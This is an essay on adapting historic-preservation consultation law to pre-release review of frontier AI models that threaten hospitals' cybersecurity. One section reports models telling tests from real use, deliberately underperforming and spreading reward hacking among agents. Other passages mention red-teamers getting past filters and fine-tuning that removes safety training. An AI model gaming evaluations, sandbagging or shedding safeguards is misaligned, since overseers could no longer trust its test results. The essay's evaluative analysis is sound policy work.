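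The example model could do a lot of damage without meeting this definition. If a criminal gang chooses the hospitals and directs the attacks, the model is acting with human oversight. 300 separate break-ins at $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. California wanted companies to plan for rare disasters, and the definition suits that purpose, but it is a bad trigger for consulting hospitals.

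Such an effect would also be difficult to prove. The agency would need a detailed scenario covering who would attack, which obstacle the model would remove for them, how many people they could hurt and how likely all of this was. Experiments can inform parts of the scenario. For instance, researchers can test whether the model helps beginners with harmless laboratory tasks that resemble dangerous ones. The overall assessment would still depend heavily on expert judgment, because nobody can stage a real attack to test it.

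#### Effects on rights or jobs

Congress could instead count ordinary harms, such as unfair decisions and lost work. These are more likely than catastrophes, and the people who suffer them can often describe them well.

Evaluators can gather evidence on rights only for a particular use of a model. If an agency wanted a model to help decide disability claims, they could give the model past cases and compare its errors across groups of applicants. They could not do this for every use that customers might invent. Evidence on jobs would come from payroll records, which would let evaluators compare occupations whose work the model can and can't do. Those records arrive months after a release, so a finding before release would be a forecast. Even with the records, it is hard to separate one model's effect from that of its rivals.

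This test could also flag every release. Most frontier models will probably put somebody out of work, and if every release has an adverse effect, the finding no longer helps the agency decide where to spend its time. These harms seem better suited to a review of how a particular employer or agency uses a model.

#### Added risk

The remaining option is to ask how much a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) set out this approach, called marginal risk, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They compare a model with existing tools such as search engines and ask how well existing defenses would cope. They applied the approach to models with downloadable weights and found that most research on misuse had not measured the added risk.

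The best evidence would be a controlled comparison. Evaluators could give the same hacking task to three similar groups of people: one with the example model, one with the best model already available, and one with ordinary tools. The differences in success and speed would show what the example model adds. The agency could then combine that result with what it knows about how quickly hospitals install fixes.

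This is the closest of the four to Section 106, because it is based on change. It also sensibly accounts for rival models. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, publishing the example model's weights does little further harm, and delaying the release would achieve little.

The main weakness of this baseline is that small changes add up. Suppose each of ten successive models cuts the time needed to write an attack by 15% compared with the one before. No single model looks alarming, but with the tenth, attackers need only about a fifth of the original time. Schifman and Mackenzie's proposal for views has the same weakness, since a new tower would be compared with the current landscape, including all the earlier towers. That may be reasonable for a valley already full of towers, where the view is gone and needs no protection, but patients in a hospital that has become easier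 to attack can still be harmed. An AI agency should therefore keep the same baseline for a year or so at a time and add up the changes since it was set.

Added risk is probably the best of the four definitions of an adverse effect. The catastrophic definition makes more sense for emergency powers, where a high bar is appropriate.

### Two models put to the test

The four definitions give quite different results for the example model:

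| Definition | March release, through a filtered interface | September release, as downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Adverse effect | Adverse effect |
| Catastrophic harm, as in SB 53 | Doubtful, since people would direct the attacks and hit hospitals separately | Doubtful, unless the model can run a very large attack unsupervised |
| Rights or jobs | Forecasts only | Some evidence from six months of use, but hard to separate from other models' effects |
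| Added risk | Depends on how well the filters work | Adverse effect, unless equally capable weights are already available |

Under the added-risk test, the agency might find no adverse effect in March, provided the filters stay on. If the company later weakened them, consultation would reopen, as it would if the state changed its plans for the ramp. The agency could not enforce that condition on people who downloaded the weights in September.

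The evidence about real models is less clear. When Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

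An agency that treated hacking as a single category would have struggled with this result. The two abilities threaten hospitals in different ways. A model that is good at exploiting flaws endangers hospitals that have not installed fixes for publicly known flaws, and those hospitals need time and technicians. Even a hospital that has installed every fix is at risk from a model that is good at finding new flaws, because no fix exists for them yet. In that case, the software makers need early access. On Epoch's evidence, the agency could have found an adverse effect from exploitation and recorded the question about finding new flaws as open, which would have been enough to start talking to hospitals about old flaws.

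The seven-month figure is also a useful way to express added risk. On this estimate, other models would have reached the same ability eventually, and the harm is that defenders have seven months less to prepare. The estimate depends on the trend continuing and on benchmarks that may not closely resemble a hospital's network, but it is still easier to act on than a bare statement that the model is dangerous.

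Epoch's review of a model announced in April appeared in June. The government would have less time than that under either Warner's bill or the executive order. Government testers would have better access than Epoch did, but they should expect some questions to remain open when the review period ends.

### How far to trust the tests

An archaeologist's survey can miss a burial site, but a model, unlike a burial site, might also behave differently because it is being examined. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This matters more for tests of behavior, such as whether a model refuses to help a criminal, than for tests of ability, because a model can't fake a successful break-in to a properly secured test system. But a model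 could deliberately do badly, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability. Monitoring models is getting harder too, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

Developers can also distort results without meaning to. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on cases resembling one test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. If an agency published its exact test and never changed it, the results might soon reflect how well developers had prepared for it. The agency should keep some tests secret and replace them often.

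Some effects only appear when many copies of a model work together. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026). Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, so a reviewer who tested one agent at a time would have missed this behavior.

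Other effects appear because users have ideas that testers did not. In the fall of 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026). This was harmless, but a government test suite would probably not have included an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. With millions of users, somebody will eventually try almost everything, including uses an agency would have wanted to know about in advance.

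These problems are a strong reason for the agency to check its March findings on the example model against later events before making its September findings. If it predicted in March that the filters would stop nearly all attacks, it should compare that prediction with the company's records of misuse. A wrong prediction would be good evidence that the tests were too easy.

### False alarms, missed harms and the burden of proof

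Any test will flag some harmless models and clear some dangerous ones. Suppose an agency reviews 100 models, 10 of which would do serious harm. Its test catches 8 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so about half of its 17 findings are false alarms. If the agency lowers the threshold for flagging a model, it might catch 9 dangerous models but wrongly flag 27 harmless ones, which is 18 more false alarms for one more dangerous model caught.

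Whether this is a good trade depends on what a finding of adverse effect does. If it blocks the release, 18 more companies lose a product for no reason. If it only starts a few weeks of negotiation, the trade looks much better, particularly when the one dangerous model is about to become downloadable. A consultation duty can therefore use a lower threshold than a licensing system. But the threshold shouldn't be so low that every model meets it, because hospitals would stop reading the notices.

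False alarms also reduce safety, because each week of delay keeps hospitals and software makers from using the example model to fix flaws. It is still better for the agency to make its harm finding separately and weigh this benefit during negotiation. Under Section 106, a bridge that shortens everyone's journey still has an adverse effect if it ruins the mill. Developers will argue for a finding on the net effect only, but then a large benefit to big hospitals could hide a serious danger to small ones, which would never get to negotiate.

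Section 106 puts the burden on the agency to document a finding that its project does no harm, rather than on the preservation officer to prove that it does. But if a dispute over that finding goes to the Advisory Council, the Council has only 15 days to give an opinion, or 30 if it extends the deadline. If it misses the deadline, the agency has met its obligations and can go ahead.

In an AI review, the developer should have to produce most of the evidence, because it has the model and the test results. A hospital can't prove what a model it has never used will do to its network, so it should only have to describe a plausible way for the harm to happen, such as through an attack on a scanner that no longer gets security updates. Because no one can prove a model harmless, the law should ask the developer for specific evidence, such as results on the agency's tests, a comparison with models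 already available, and a report from outside experts who spent a set number of hours trying to get past the model's filters.

That leaves cases where the evidence is complete but inconclusive, as it was on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. For the March release, doubt could favor the developer, as silence does under Section 106, provided the company keeps records and can withdraw the model quickly. For the September release, doubt should count as an adverse effect. The company could still publish the weights, but only after consulting the hospitals.

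## How harms would be negotiated, and what follows if talks fail

A federal agency that finds a project would have adverse effects must negotiate, but no one has to agree. Most Section 106 negotiations end in a signed agreement. If the talks fail, the agency can still approve the project after its head considers and responds to the Advisory Council's comments.

### From notice to signature

Under the 2004 regulations, the agency first notifies the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation of the adverse effect and sends it the evidence. The agency must invite the Council into the talks if the project would harm a National Historic Landmark, the highest grade of historic place. Any consulting party can also ask the Council to join, and the Council has 15 days to decide.

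The agency then consults on ways to avoid, minimize or mitigate the harm. For the bridge beside the textile mill, the state could avoid the harm by building upstream, or minimize it by narrowing the ramp so that it misses the mill yard. It could mitigate, or make up for, any remaining damage, perhaps by paying to repair the mill's roof. The Advisory Council's *Guidance on Section 106 Agreement Documents* (2015) recommends reconsidering avoidance before anyone drafts an agreement. It also warns agencies not to bring a draft to the first meeting, because the other parties will assume the agency has already made up its mind.

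If the agency and the preservation officer agree, they sign a memorandum of agreement and send the Council a copy before the agency approves the project. If the Council joined the talks, it must sign too. The agency can invite others to sign, and should invite anyone who takes on a duty under the agreement, such as the company building the project. The agreement is valid even if an invited party refuses to sign, but one that signs can later seek to amend or end it. The agency may invite a neighborhood society only to "concur", which records the society's support but gives it no power over the terms.

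The signed memorandum legally binds the agency. It must include provisions for ending the agreement and for reconsidering its terms if the project hasn't gone ahead within a set time. The parties can add monitoring, or a plan in case workers dig up something unexpected. The agency usually binds the company by making compliance a condition of the permit or grant.

Nike Site Summit, a Cold War missile base in the mountains above Anchorage, is a good example of a negotiated result. In 2007, the Army proposed demolishing almost half of the decaying site (Advisory Council, 2019). The parties eventually agreed that the Army could remove some structures while volunteers stabilized others, and the volunteers later led public tours. Their willingness to repair the buildings for free gave the Army an option it had lacked.

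### Ending the talks

The agency, the preservation officer or the Council can end the talks by explaining in writing why continuing would be useless. If a state preservation officer ends them, the agency and the Council can sign an agreement without that officer. If the agency or the Council ends them, or a tribal officer does so over a project on tribal land, the Council has 45 days to hear the views of the parties and the public and write formal comments.

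The head of the agency must consider the comments before making a final decision, then explain the decision in writing, show that the comments were considered, and make the record public. The regulations forbid the agency head to delegate this work. A revision note in the U.S. Code supports a narrower reading, under which the agency head must personally document the decision but can delegate other Section 106 duties. Under either reading, the agency head must defend the project in writing without having spent years negotiating it.

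Cape Wind was a private plan to build 130 wind turbines in Nantucket Sound, off Cape Cod. The Interior Department had to approve it because the turbines would stand in federal waters. Two Wampanoag tribes objected that the turbines would block the view of the sunrise used in their ceremonies and disturb a seabed where their ancestors might lie. In January 2010 the keeper of the National Register found the entire Sound eligible for listing. Schifman and Mackenzie note that the parties could not agree on mitigation. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ended the talks on March 1.

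The Council sent its comments on April 2, advising Salazar not to approve the project. Salazar approved it on April 28, on conditions that included more archaeological surveys of the seabed and less lighting on the turbines. His decision came 58 days after the talks ended. The Council's advice did not stop the project, but the developer never built the wind farm, mainly because it lost its contracts to sell the power.

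A walkout can delay a project for longer than that. In August 2024, Idaho's preservation officer ended the talks over Lava Ridge, a planned wind farm in the state, even though the Bureau of Land Management had cut its capacity by about 40%. The nearest turbine would have been nine miles from Minidoka, a camp where the government imprisoned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The Council commented in late October, and the Bureau published its approval in early December. Schifman and Mackenzie argue that this delay kept construction from starting before January 2025, when the new Trump administration could cancel the project. They acknowledge that the administration might have cancelled it even after construction had begun.

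The 2026 Act may have made it easier for agencies to end a dispute. In October, the Coalition of Large Tribes asked senators to remove an override that agencies could use at their "sole discretion" and to add Council review of unresolved consultations. It is unclear whether the final text did either. The Advisory Council's July 2026 draft rule would also let an agency record that other considerations outweigh the harm. An AI law should copy the older rule, which requires a response to specific criticism, because writing that response takes more thought than recording that a project is worth the harm.

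### Photographs, podcasts and a fitness lane

Suppose the state can't build the bridge without demolishing the mill. Before the demolition, architects can measure and draw the building, photograph every floor and interview former workers. The Historic American Buildings Survey, which began in 1933, has put thousands of such records in the Library of Congress.

Documenting a historic place counts as mitigation because a place can matter for what people learn from it, and a good record preserves some of that. If an archaeological site is eligible for the National Register only because of the information it contains, a careful excavation may preserve most of its value even though it destroys the site. Drawings of a church where people still worship preserve much less of its value.

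Other measures have even less to do with the harm. Schifman and Mackenzie list several from recent agreements:

- The developer of Empire Wind, an offshore wind farm, agreed to fund a fitness lane near a New Jersey boardwalk.
- The company building the Susquehanna-Roseland power line had to pay for podcasts.
- Ocean Wind 1, another offshore wind farm, agreed to fund improvements for visitors to Lucy the Margate Elephant, a roadside attraction about 20 miles away.

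Schifman and Mackenzie accept that some of these measures may have public value. They object that the regulations don't require a measure to be related or proportionate to the harm, so consulting parties can hold out for unrelated benefits. A defender of these deals could reply that developers can't hide a wind farm, so they can only compensate the affected town with something else it wants.

They want Congress to declare that Section 106 requires no mitigation. Congress could instead require each mitigation measure to address a particular harm. In the *Te-Moak* case, which they cite with approval, a federal appeals court accepted a plan to keep mineral exploration away from the specific caves, burial places and other features that made a large area historic.

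An AI agreement could drift in the same way. A developer would probably rather fund cybersecurity scholarships than delay a release by two months, and a politician might enjoy announcing them. Like the drawings of the mill, a detailed public report on the example model could teach researchers a lot, but it would leave hospitals just as exposed as before. The law should require each term to specify the danger it reduces and the people it protects. Paying technicians to install security fixes at small hospitals would meet that requirement, while the scholarships would not.

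### An agreement for the example model

A Section 106 memorandum works because the agency controls a permit or a grant. The example model's release needs neither, so an agreement that bound only the Commerce Department would have almost no effect. The statute would have to make the developer a required signatory and make its promises binding.

The developer would sign mainly to avoid delay. If the talks failed on February 14 and the law forbade release during a 45-day comment period, the company would have to wait until March 31. A company that planned to launch on March 1 might accept many conditions to avoid losing that month. The other side could exploit this by stalling, so the talks would need a deadline.

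Suppose the government's testers got past the model's filters often enough for the agency to find an adverse effect from the March release. The commerce secretary, CISA and the company could sign an agreement like this one, with invented numbers:

1. **Staged access.** Makers of hospital software and 20 hospitals can use the model from February 1 to find and fix flaws. Customers whose identity the company has checked can use it from March 1, and everyone else from May 1.
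2. **Misuse safeguards.** The company will block requests for working attacks unless the user has shown that they may test the target. Outside experts will try to get past the filters before each stage. If more than 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, the next stage waits.
3. **Monitoring.** The company will keep usage logs for 180 days and search them for signs of attacks on hospitals. It will give CISA a monthly summary without customers' names.
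4. **Incident reports.** The company will tell CISA within 24 hours if the model has probably helped in a real attack, and send a full report within 15 days.
5. **Withdrawal.** The company will suspend public access within 24 hours if an attacker uses the model to disrupt patient care, or if someone publishes a reliable way past the filters and the company can't fix it in three days. Access can resume once the model passes the filter test again.
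6. **End date.** The agreement lasts a year, unless a second agreement about the weights replaces it. The company will not publish the weights until the agency has finished reviewing that release.

The May date gives small hospitals the 60 days they need to install a fix. A hospital that receives the fix by March 1 will be ready just before the public gets the model.

The terms also depend on each other. If a filter fails once in 100 attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once, so the developer also has to detect repeated attempts and close the account. The developer would probably resist the withdrawal term most, because withdrawal could lose it paying customers overnight. But settling the conditions in advance means nobody has to negotiate them during an emergency, such as when a hospital is turning ambulances away.

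The agreement should also cover harmful capabilities discovered after release, as a Section 106 memorandum can cover objects found during construction. If users find that the model can also attack water systems, for example, the parties should meet again and include the water utilities. Health-ISAC, the hospitals' warning network, could sign if it agreed to pass fixes on to hospitals. Individual hospitals could concur, but their refusal should not block the agreement.

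If the talks failed, an independent board could comment on the release, as the Advisory Council does on projects under Section 106. Warner's proposed AI Risk Board could do this if Congress added members from hospitals and other exposed groups. But it is not obvious who should have to answer the board's comments. Salazar could still have rejected Cape Wind after reading the Council's advice, whereas the commerce secretary would not be deciding whether to approve a release. The developer's chief executive could still change the plan, so the law should require the chief executive to answer the board personally and in public before the release.

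### What developers have done without an agreement

Developers have already adopted some of these terms voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Under Project Glasswing, a form of staged access, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so users could still get an answer without the stronger model's full ability.

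Anthropic now varies access by type of customer. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An agreement for the example model could use a similar arrangement, because a hospital's security team may need answers that a filter should refuse to give an unknown user.

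OpenAI has put more emphasis on justifying its decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But a regulator must accept an oil company's safety case, while OpenAI reviews its own.

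A safety case would be a good starting point for negotiation, because without one the agreement might contain promises that don't address the real danger. If the company argued that its filters would stop nearly all attacks on hospitals, for example, hospital staff could point out that the tests had left out the software on the hospitals' scanners. The agreement would then turn the company's answers into promises. Without an agreement, the company would be free to change its plan.

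These measures show that staged access and filters are practical for a company that wants to sell its model, but they are weaker evidence that companies would accept the same terms from a government. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members and decided when to begin wider release. A hospital outside the program had no right to join or to argue for a later date, and Anthropic could have changed the plan without asking anyone. Under a memorandum, the company would need the other signatories' consent to change the terms. That requirement would matter most when a rival was about to release a similar model and the company was tempted to weaken its filters.

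### Weights cannot be recalled

Preservation groups often defend Section 106 as a way to make officials think before they do something permanent. The National Coalition to Protect and Strengthen Section 106, in *Three Threats. One Historic Choice for Congress* (2026), described it as requiring an informed decision before irreversible harm. Publishing a model's weights fits that description better than opening an interface does, but it also leaves much less for an agreement to control:

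| Term | Model behind an interface | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | The company can widen access gradually | Works only until someone shares a copy |
| Misuse safeguards | The company can improve its filters | Users can remove them |
| Monitoring | The company can search its logs | The company has no logs of private use |
| Incident reports | The company can often trace the account | The company may learn of attacks from the news |
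| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off | The company cannot recall the copies |
| End date | The parties can renegotiate | The copies outlast the agreement |

Removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported training Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to refuse almost no harmful requests. They spent less than $200 on the Llama 2 models they altered.

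Giving the weights only to approved researchers is risky too. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

Interface access can't be fully reversed either, because criminals could keep any attack programs they had saved. The March agreement should also include security requirements for the weights, since a theft would make its withdrawal term useless.

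For the September release, the parties would mostly have to negotiate over what the company publishes and when. The company could publish a smaller model with less hacking ability, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that users would have less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this kind of filtering for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and found that their filtered models resisted a good deal of later training on the missing subject. Filtering would probably be harder for hacking, because the knowledge overlaps so much with ordinary programming. It would also mean training a new model, so the parties would need to discuss it long before September.

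Timing is easier to negotiate. Suppose 40% of the roughly 6,000 US hospitals will have installed the important fixes by September, 85% by December and 90% by the following June. Delaying the release from September to December would protect another 2,700 hospitals, but delaying it six more months would protect only 300 more. December looks like a reasonable compromise, though the 600 hospitals still without the fixes in June might object. Some of them may have equipment that will never receive a fix, and they would need money to disconnect or replace it.

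If the company refused any delay, a duty only to consult would let it publish the weights once it had answered the board's comments. Cape Wind's opponents still had years to sue before anyone could install a turbine, but strangers could have copies of the example model within minutes of its release.

### A stricter duty for the worst cases

Section 106 treats a local mill and a nationally important battlefield in much the same way, but a separate rule gives extra protection to National Historic Landmarks. There are about 2,600 landmarks, compared with roughly 100,000 listings on the National Register. Under 54 U.S.C. 306107, if a project may directly and adversely affect a landmark, the agency must plan and act to minimize the harm "to the maximum extent possible". The agency must also notify the interior secretary, and the Council can ask the secretary for a report.

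This duty still doesn't amount to a veto. The Interior Department's 1998 guidelines advise agencies to consider all prudent and feasible ways to avoid harming a landmark. If those would cost too much or defeat the project's purpose, the agency weighs the project's goals against the landmark's importance and the size of the harm. But the agency can't hear a workable proposal for reducing the harm and then ignore it, which Section 106 alone would allow.

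An AI law could have a similar higher tier for irreversible releases that are likely to cause serious harm. Congress could list a few services in advance, such as emergency medical care, drinking water and the power grid, just as the interior secretary designates landmarks before anyone proposes a project near them. If the agency found that publishing a model's weights would seriously increase the danger to one of these services, the developer would have to adopt every practical measure that substantially reduced the harm. The developer could reject a measure only by showing that it would not work or would defeat the purpose of the release.

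For the example model, the December date would probably pass this test, because the company could still publish the same weights three months later. A permanent ban would fail because it would defeat the whole purpose. The hard cases would be in between, such as a demand that the company publish a much weaker model. Congress should also omit the word "directly" so that the AI version covers misuse by others.

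The higher tier would give hospitals more bargaining power when they need it most, but the government would have to judge which measures were practical, which would make a consultation duty less politically appealing. As under the landmark rule, the developer could still go ahead if no practical measure reduced the harm enough. Congress would need to create a separate power, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, to stop the release of a model whose weights nobody should publish.

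## What courts could enforce, and what the Constitution allows

An agency that skips part of a Section 106 review can lose in court, which is a large part of why agencies follow the steps. A pre-release consultation duty would need a similar legal threat. But Section 106 lawsuits mostly challenge a federal approval, and a model release doesn't need one. Congress could put the duty on developers instead. Courts could then enforce it, but it would raise constitutional objections that Section 106 mostly avoids.

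### How a Section 106 claim runs

Suppose the Federal Highway Administration pays for the bridge without consulting anyone about the mill. A local preservation society would normally sue the agency, not the builder. It would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, because several courts have held that the preservation law gives private parties no right to sue. Environmental claims take the same route. Sankar (2026) writes in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that plaintiffs can enforce the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) only through an APA lawsuit.

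Courts usually decide these cases without a trial. The agency files the letters, surveys and notes it had when it made its decision, and the judge asks whether the decision was arbitrary or broke the law. The agency must have followed the required steps, considered the important evidence and given a reason consistent with that evidence. If it did, the judge must let the state demolish the mill, even if the judge would have chosen to save it.

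Judges defer less on questions of law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to decide for themselves what a statute means. So in an AI case, a judge would decide independently what counts as a release, but would probably accept the government testers' view of how well a filter worked.

The Advisory Council's opinions do little to change this. In *Vieux Carré Property Owners v. Brown* (1991), residents of New Orleans's French Quarter challenged the Army Corps of Engineers over a riverfront park and aquarium. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, treated the Council's comments as advisory. A court could therefore have asked whether Interior Secretary Salazar considered the Council's advice on Cape Wind, but not whether he should have followed it.

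### What a court can order

If the preservation society wins, the judge has three main options.

The judge can cancel the approval, which lawyers call vacatur. The state then can't spend the federal money until the agency does the review properly and approves the bridge again. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, says courts have called vacatur the "ordinary" remedy for an APA violation. They typically use it when an agency did no review or made an error that casts serious doubt on its decision.

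The judge can instead send the decision back and leave the approval in force while the agency corrects its mistake. Many courts weigh the seriousness of the error against the disruption that cancelling the approval would cause, which favors projects that are already built. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Corps in *Semonite*, the towers were already standing in the James River. The trial judge sent the permit back without cancelling it, and the towers stayed up.

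The third option is an injunction, an order to stop work. Hite describes injunctions as less common, because the judge must also consider the harm, the interests on each side and the public interest. For the mill, a preliminary injunction like the one the Quechan Tribe won matters most, because a crew can demolish the building long before a court reaches a final decision.

The litigation over SunZia, a long power line across the Southwest, shows what happens without one. The Bureau of Land Management approved the route in 2015 under an agreement that left some of the work on historic places for later. In 2023 it authorized construction in Arizona's San Pedro Valley. Two Tribes and two nonprofits sued in January 2024, arguing that the Bureau had never decided whether the valley as a whole was a historic property. The trial judge refused to stop construction and later dismissed the case, partly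 because it was filed years too late.

The Ninth Circuit revived the lawsuit on May 27, 2025, in *Tohono O'odham Nation v. Department of the Interior*. It held that the challengers had plausibly alleged that the Bureau broke its own agreement by letting construction begin. But the ruling didn't stop the work, and the case was still undecided in June 2026, after the line had opened.

Schifman and Mackenzie want Congress to limit lawsuits to the original approval, so that nobody could sue over how an agency later carries out a preservation agreement. They also want courts to normally respond to procedural errors by sending the decision back to the agency without cancelling it. Their concern about endless litigation is fair, but if an agreement postpones part of the survey until after approval, a later lawsuit may be the only way to enforce that part. The agreement for the example model would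 have the same problem, because it relies on filter tests that take place after the March launch.

### Seven County and section 1110

Two days after the SunZia ruling, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the case about the Utah oil railroad. The Court limited which effects an agency must study and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of an environmental review. It added that a flawed study need not lead a court to cancel a project, at least when there is no reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a better study. The Institute for Progress argues in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* that this comment on remedies isn't binding precedent and doesn't address preliminary injunctions.

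*Seven County* was a NEPA case, but courts often treat NEPA and Section 106 as similar procedural statutes, so agencies will probably cite the decision in both kinds of cases. Agencies were already winning 71% of the challenges to energy projects that appeals courts decided from 2013 to 2022, according to a Breakthrough Institute study cited in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

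Section 1110 of the December 2026 Act limits NEPA lawsuits much further:

- **Deadline:** Challengers have 150 days to sue, where they previously had up to six years.
- **Who may sue:** Only people who raised the issue in their own comments, and who allege "direct harm", can bring a case.
- **Remedy:** A court that finds a violation can only send the review back. The project can continue in the meantime.
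- **Early orders:** A court can't issue a preliminary injunction based on a possible NEPA violation alone.

In a critical memo on the October version, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder wrote that 150 days was plenty for anyone who had followed the review. He objected more to the rule on comments, under which someone who overlooked an issue could not sue over it, even if another person had raised it and the agency had answered badly. He also pointed out that the bill didn't define "direct harm".

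The limit on remedies is the biggest change. Camacho, Glicksman and the other law scholars who opposed the bill titled their objection "No Remedy for a Proven Violation". Sankar adds that section 1401 restricts an agency's power to change a permit after issuing it, so a corrected study might have no effect. Gerrard (2026), in *Senate Bipartisan Permit Reform Bill Would Upend Many Environmental Laws*, called the October version very good for energy project developers and very bad for opponents who want to challenge the projects in court.

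Supporters reasonably wanted to stop a late lawsuit from undoing years of work. But even the Institute for Progress wrote that a similar ban in the SPEED Act, a bill the House passed in December 2025, would make it harder for courts to hold agencies to account, although it would give companies the most predictability.

Section 1110 covers NEPA, and the Act amends Section 106 in a separate title. Barrington says the October version of that title would have barred Tribes from asking a court to stop a project that violated Section 106. It is not yet clear whether the enacted text keeps that bar. If it doesn't, opponents of a project that violated both NEPA and Section 106 may still be able to get an injunction under the preservation law. As Bookbinder reads it, section 1110 allowed preliminary injunctions under other statutes but required challengers to show a "substantial likelihood" of winning,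 which is harder to meet than the usual test.

If the enacted text makes some consultations optional, as the October bill did, a judge can't order an agency to hold them.

An AI law should not copy most of section 1110. If the example model went on sale on March 1, a 150-day deadline would let a hospital wait until July 29 to sue. If a court sent back the review of the September release, officials would be rewriting their report while strangers copied the weights. Section 1110's rule on which court hears a case is worth borrowing, though. According to ENR and EPW Democrats, the D.C. Circuit hears NEPA claims about projects with no physical location. A model release has no obvious location either, and a single court could build up some expertise.

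### Nothing for a court to cancel

Suppose Congress required the Commerce Department to consult hospitals before the example model's release, but put no duty on the company. If Commerce ignored the hospitals and one of them sued and won, the judge could order Commerce to hold the consultation, because the APA lets courts compel a specific step that a statute requires. But the company could still release the model on March 1, because it would have broken no law and there would be no approval for the judge to cancel.

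If Commerce did consult but did it badly, a court might not hear the hospital's case at all. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), courts generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences. A report that the developer is free to ignore probably has no legal consequences.

The simplest repair is a direct duty on developers, which would make it illegal to release a covered model before finishing the consultation. The government could then ask a court to stop the company. But an administration that was eager for the release, or friendly with the company, could choose not to sue.

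A standstill period would be stronger if the company had to wait for a formal decision from the agency, a notice that consultation was complete. A hospital that the agency had left out could challenge the notice, and if a judge cancelled it, the ban on release would return until the agency had consulted properly. This comes closest to Section 106, because the court would have an agency decision to cancel. The notice would still not be a license, since the agency would have to issue it after finishing the required steps, whatever it thought of the model.

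Such lawsuits would have to be very quick. There is a precedent in federal contracting, where a losing bidder who promptly protests to the Government Accountability Office usually triggers an automatic pause in the contract, and the office must decide within 100 days. An AI law could allow 5 days to sue and give the judge 14 days to decide whether to extend the standstill. The September release should pause automatically during those 19 days. An automatic pause is less necessary for the March release, because a court could still order the company to switch the model off.

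Fines would work mainly by deterrence. If releasing early is worth $200 million to a company, and it sees a 50% chance of a penalty, the fine has to exceed $400 million before waiting becomes the better choice. The $1 million maximums in state law would hardly deter it. Merger law has a similar weakness. Companies that combine before the waiting period ends face fines of more than $50,000 a day, but the record penalty, which three oil companies agreed to in January 2025, was only $5.6 million. The government might also have to go through a jury trial to collect a fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fraud penalties in its own hearings.

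Congress could also let hospitals sue the developer directly, which would help most when the government refused to act. But rivals could use such lawsuits to delay a competitor, so only consulting parties should be able to sue, and only over missed steps. Suing for damages after an attack is a poor substitute, because the hospital would have to prove that the criminals used the example model rather than another, and the company would argue that the criminals chose to attack.

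A sensible law would probably combine the reviewable notice with a large fine for ignoring it and a narrow right to sue.

### Who could bring the case

Congress can't give everyone a right to sue. Under Article III of the Constitution, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that is caused by the conduct they are challenging and that a court could remedy. A future injury counts only if it is imminent or there is a substantial risk of it. This requirement fits AI releases poorly because a release may slightly increase the danger to millions of people without anyone knowing who will be harmed.

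The best precedent for a company resisting a lawsuit is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because their fear rested on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. They also could not create standing by spending money to guard against a harm that wasn't imminent. A hospital that sued because a criminal might someday use a model against it would probably lose for the same reasons.

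The hospital would have a stronger case for standing if the government's tests had shown the example model breaking into the records system the hospital runs. It could add evidence that gangs already attack hospitals that use that system, and that it needs 60 days to install the fix. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court accepted standing that depended on how other people would predictably react to a census question, even if their reaction was illegal. So a criminal's involvement doesn't automatically break the chain of causation, although a judge might find a cyberattack much harder to predict than an unanswered census form.

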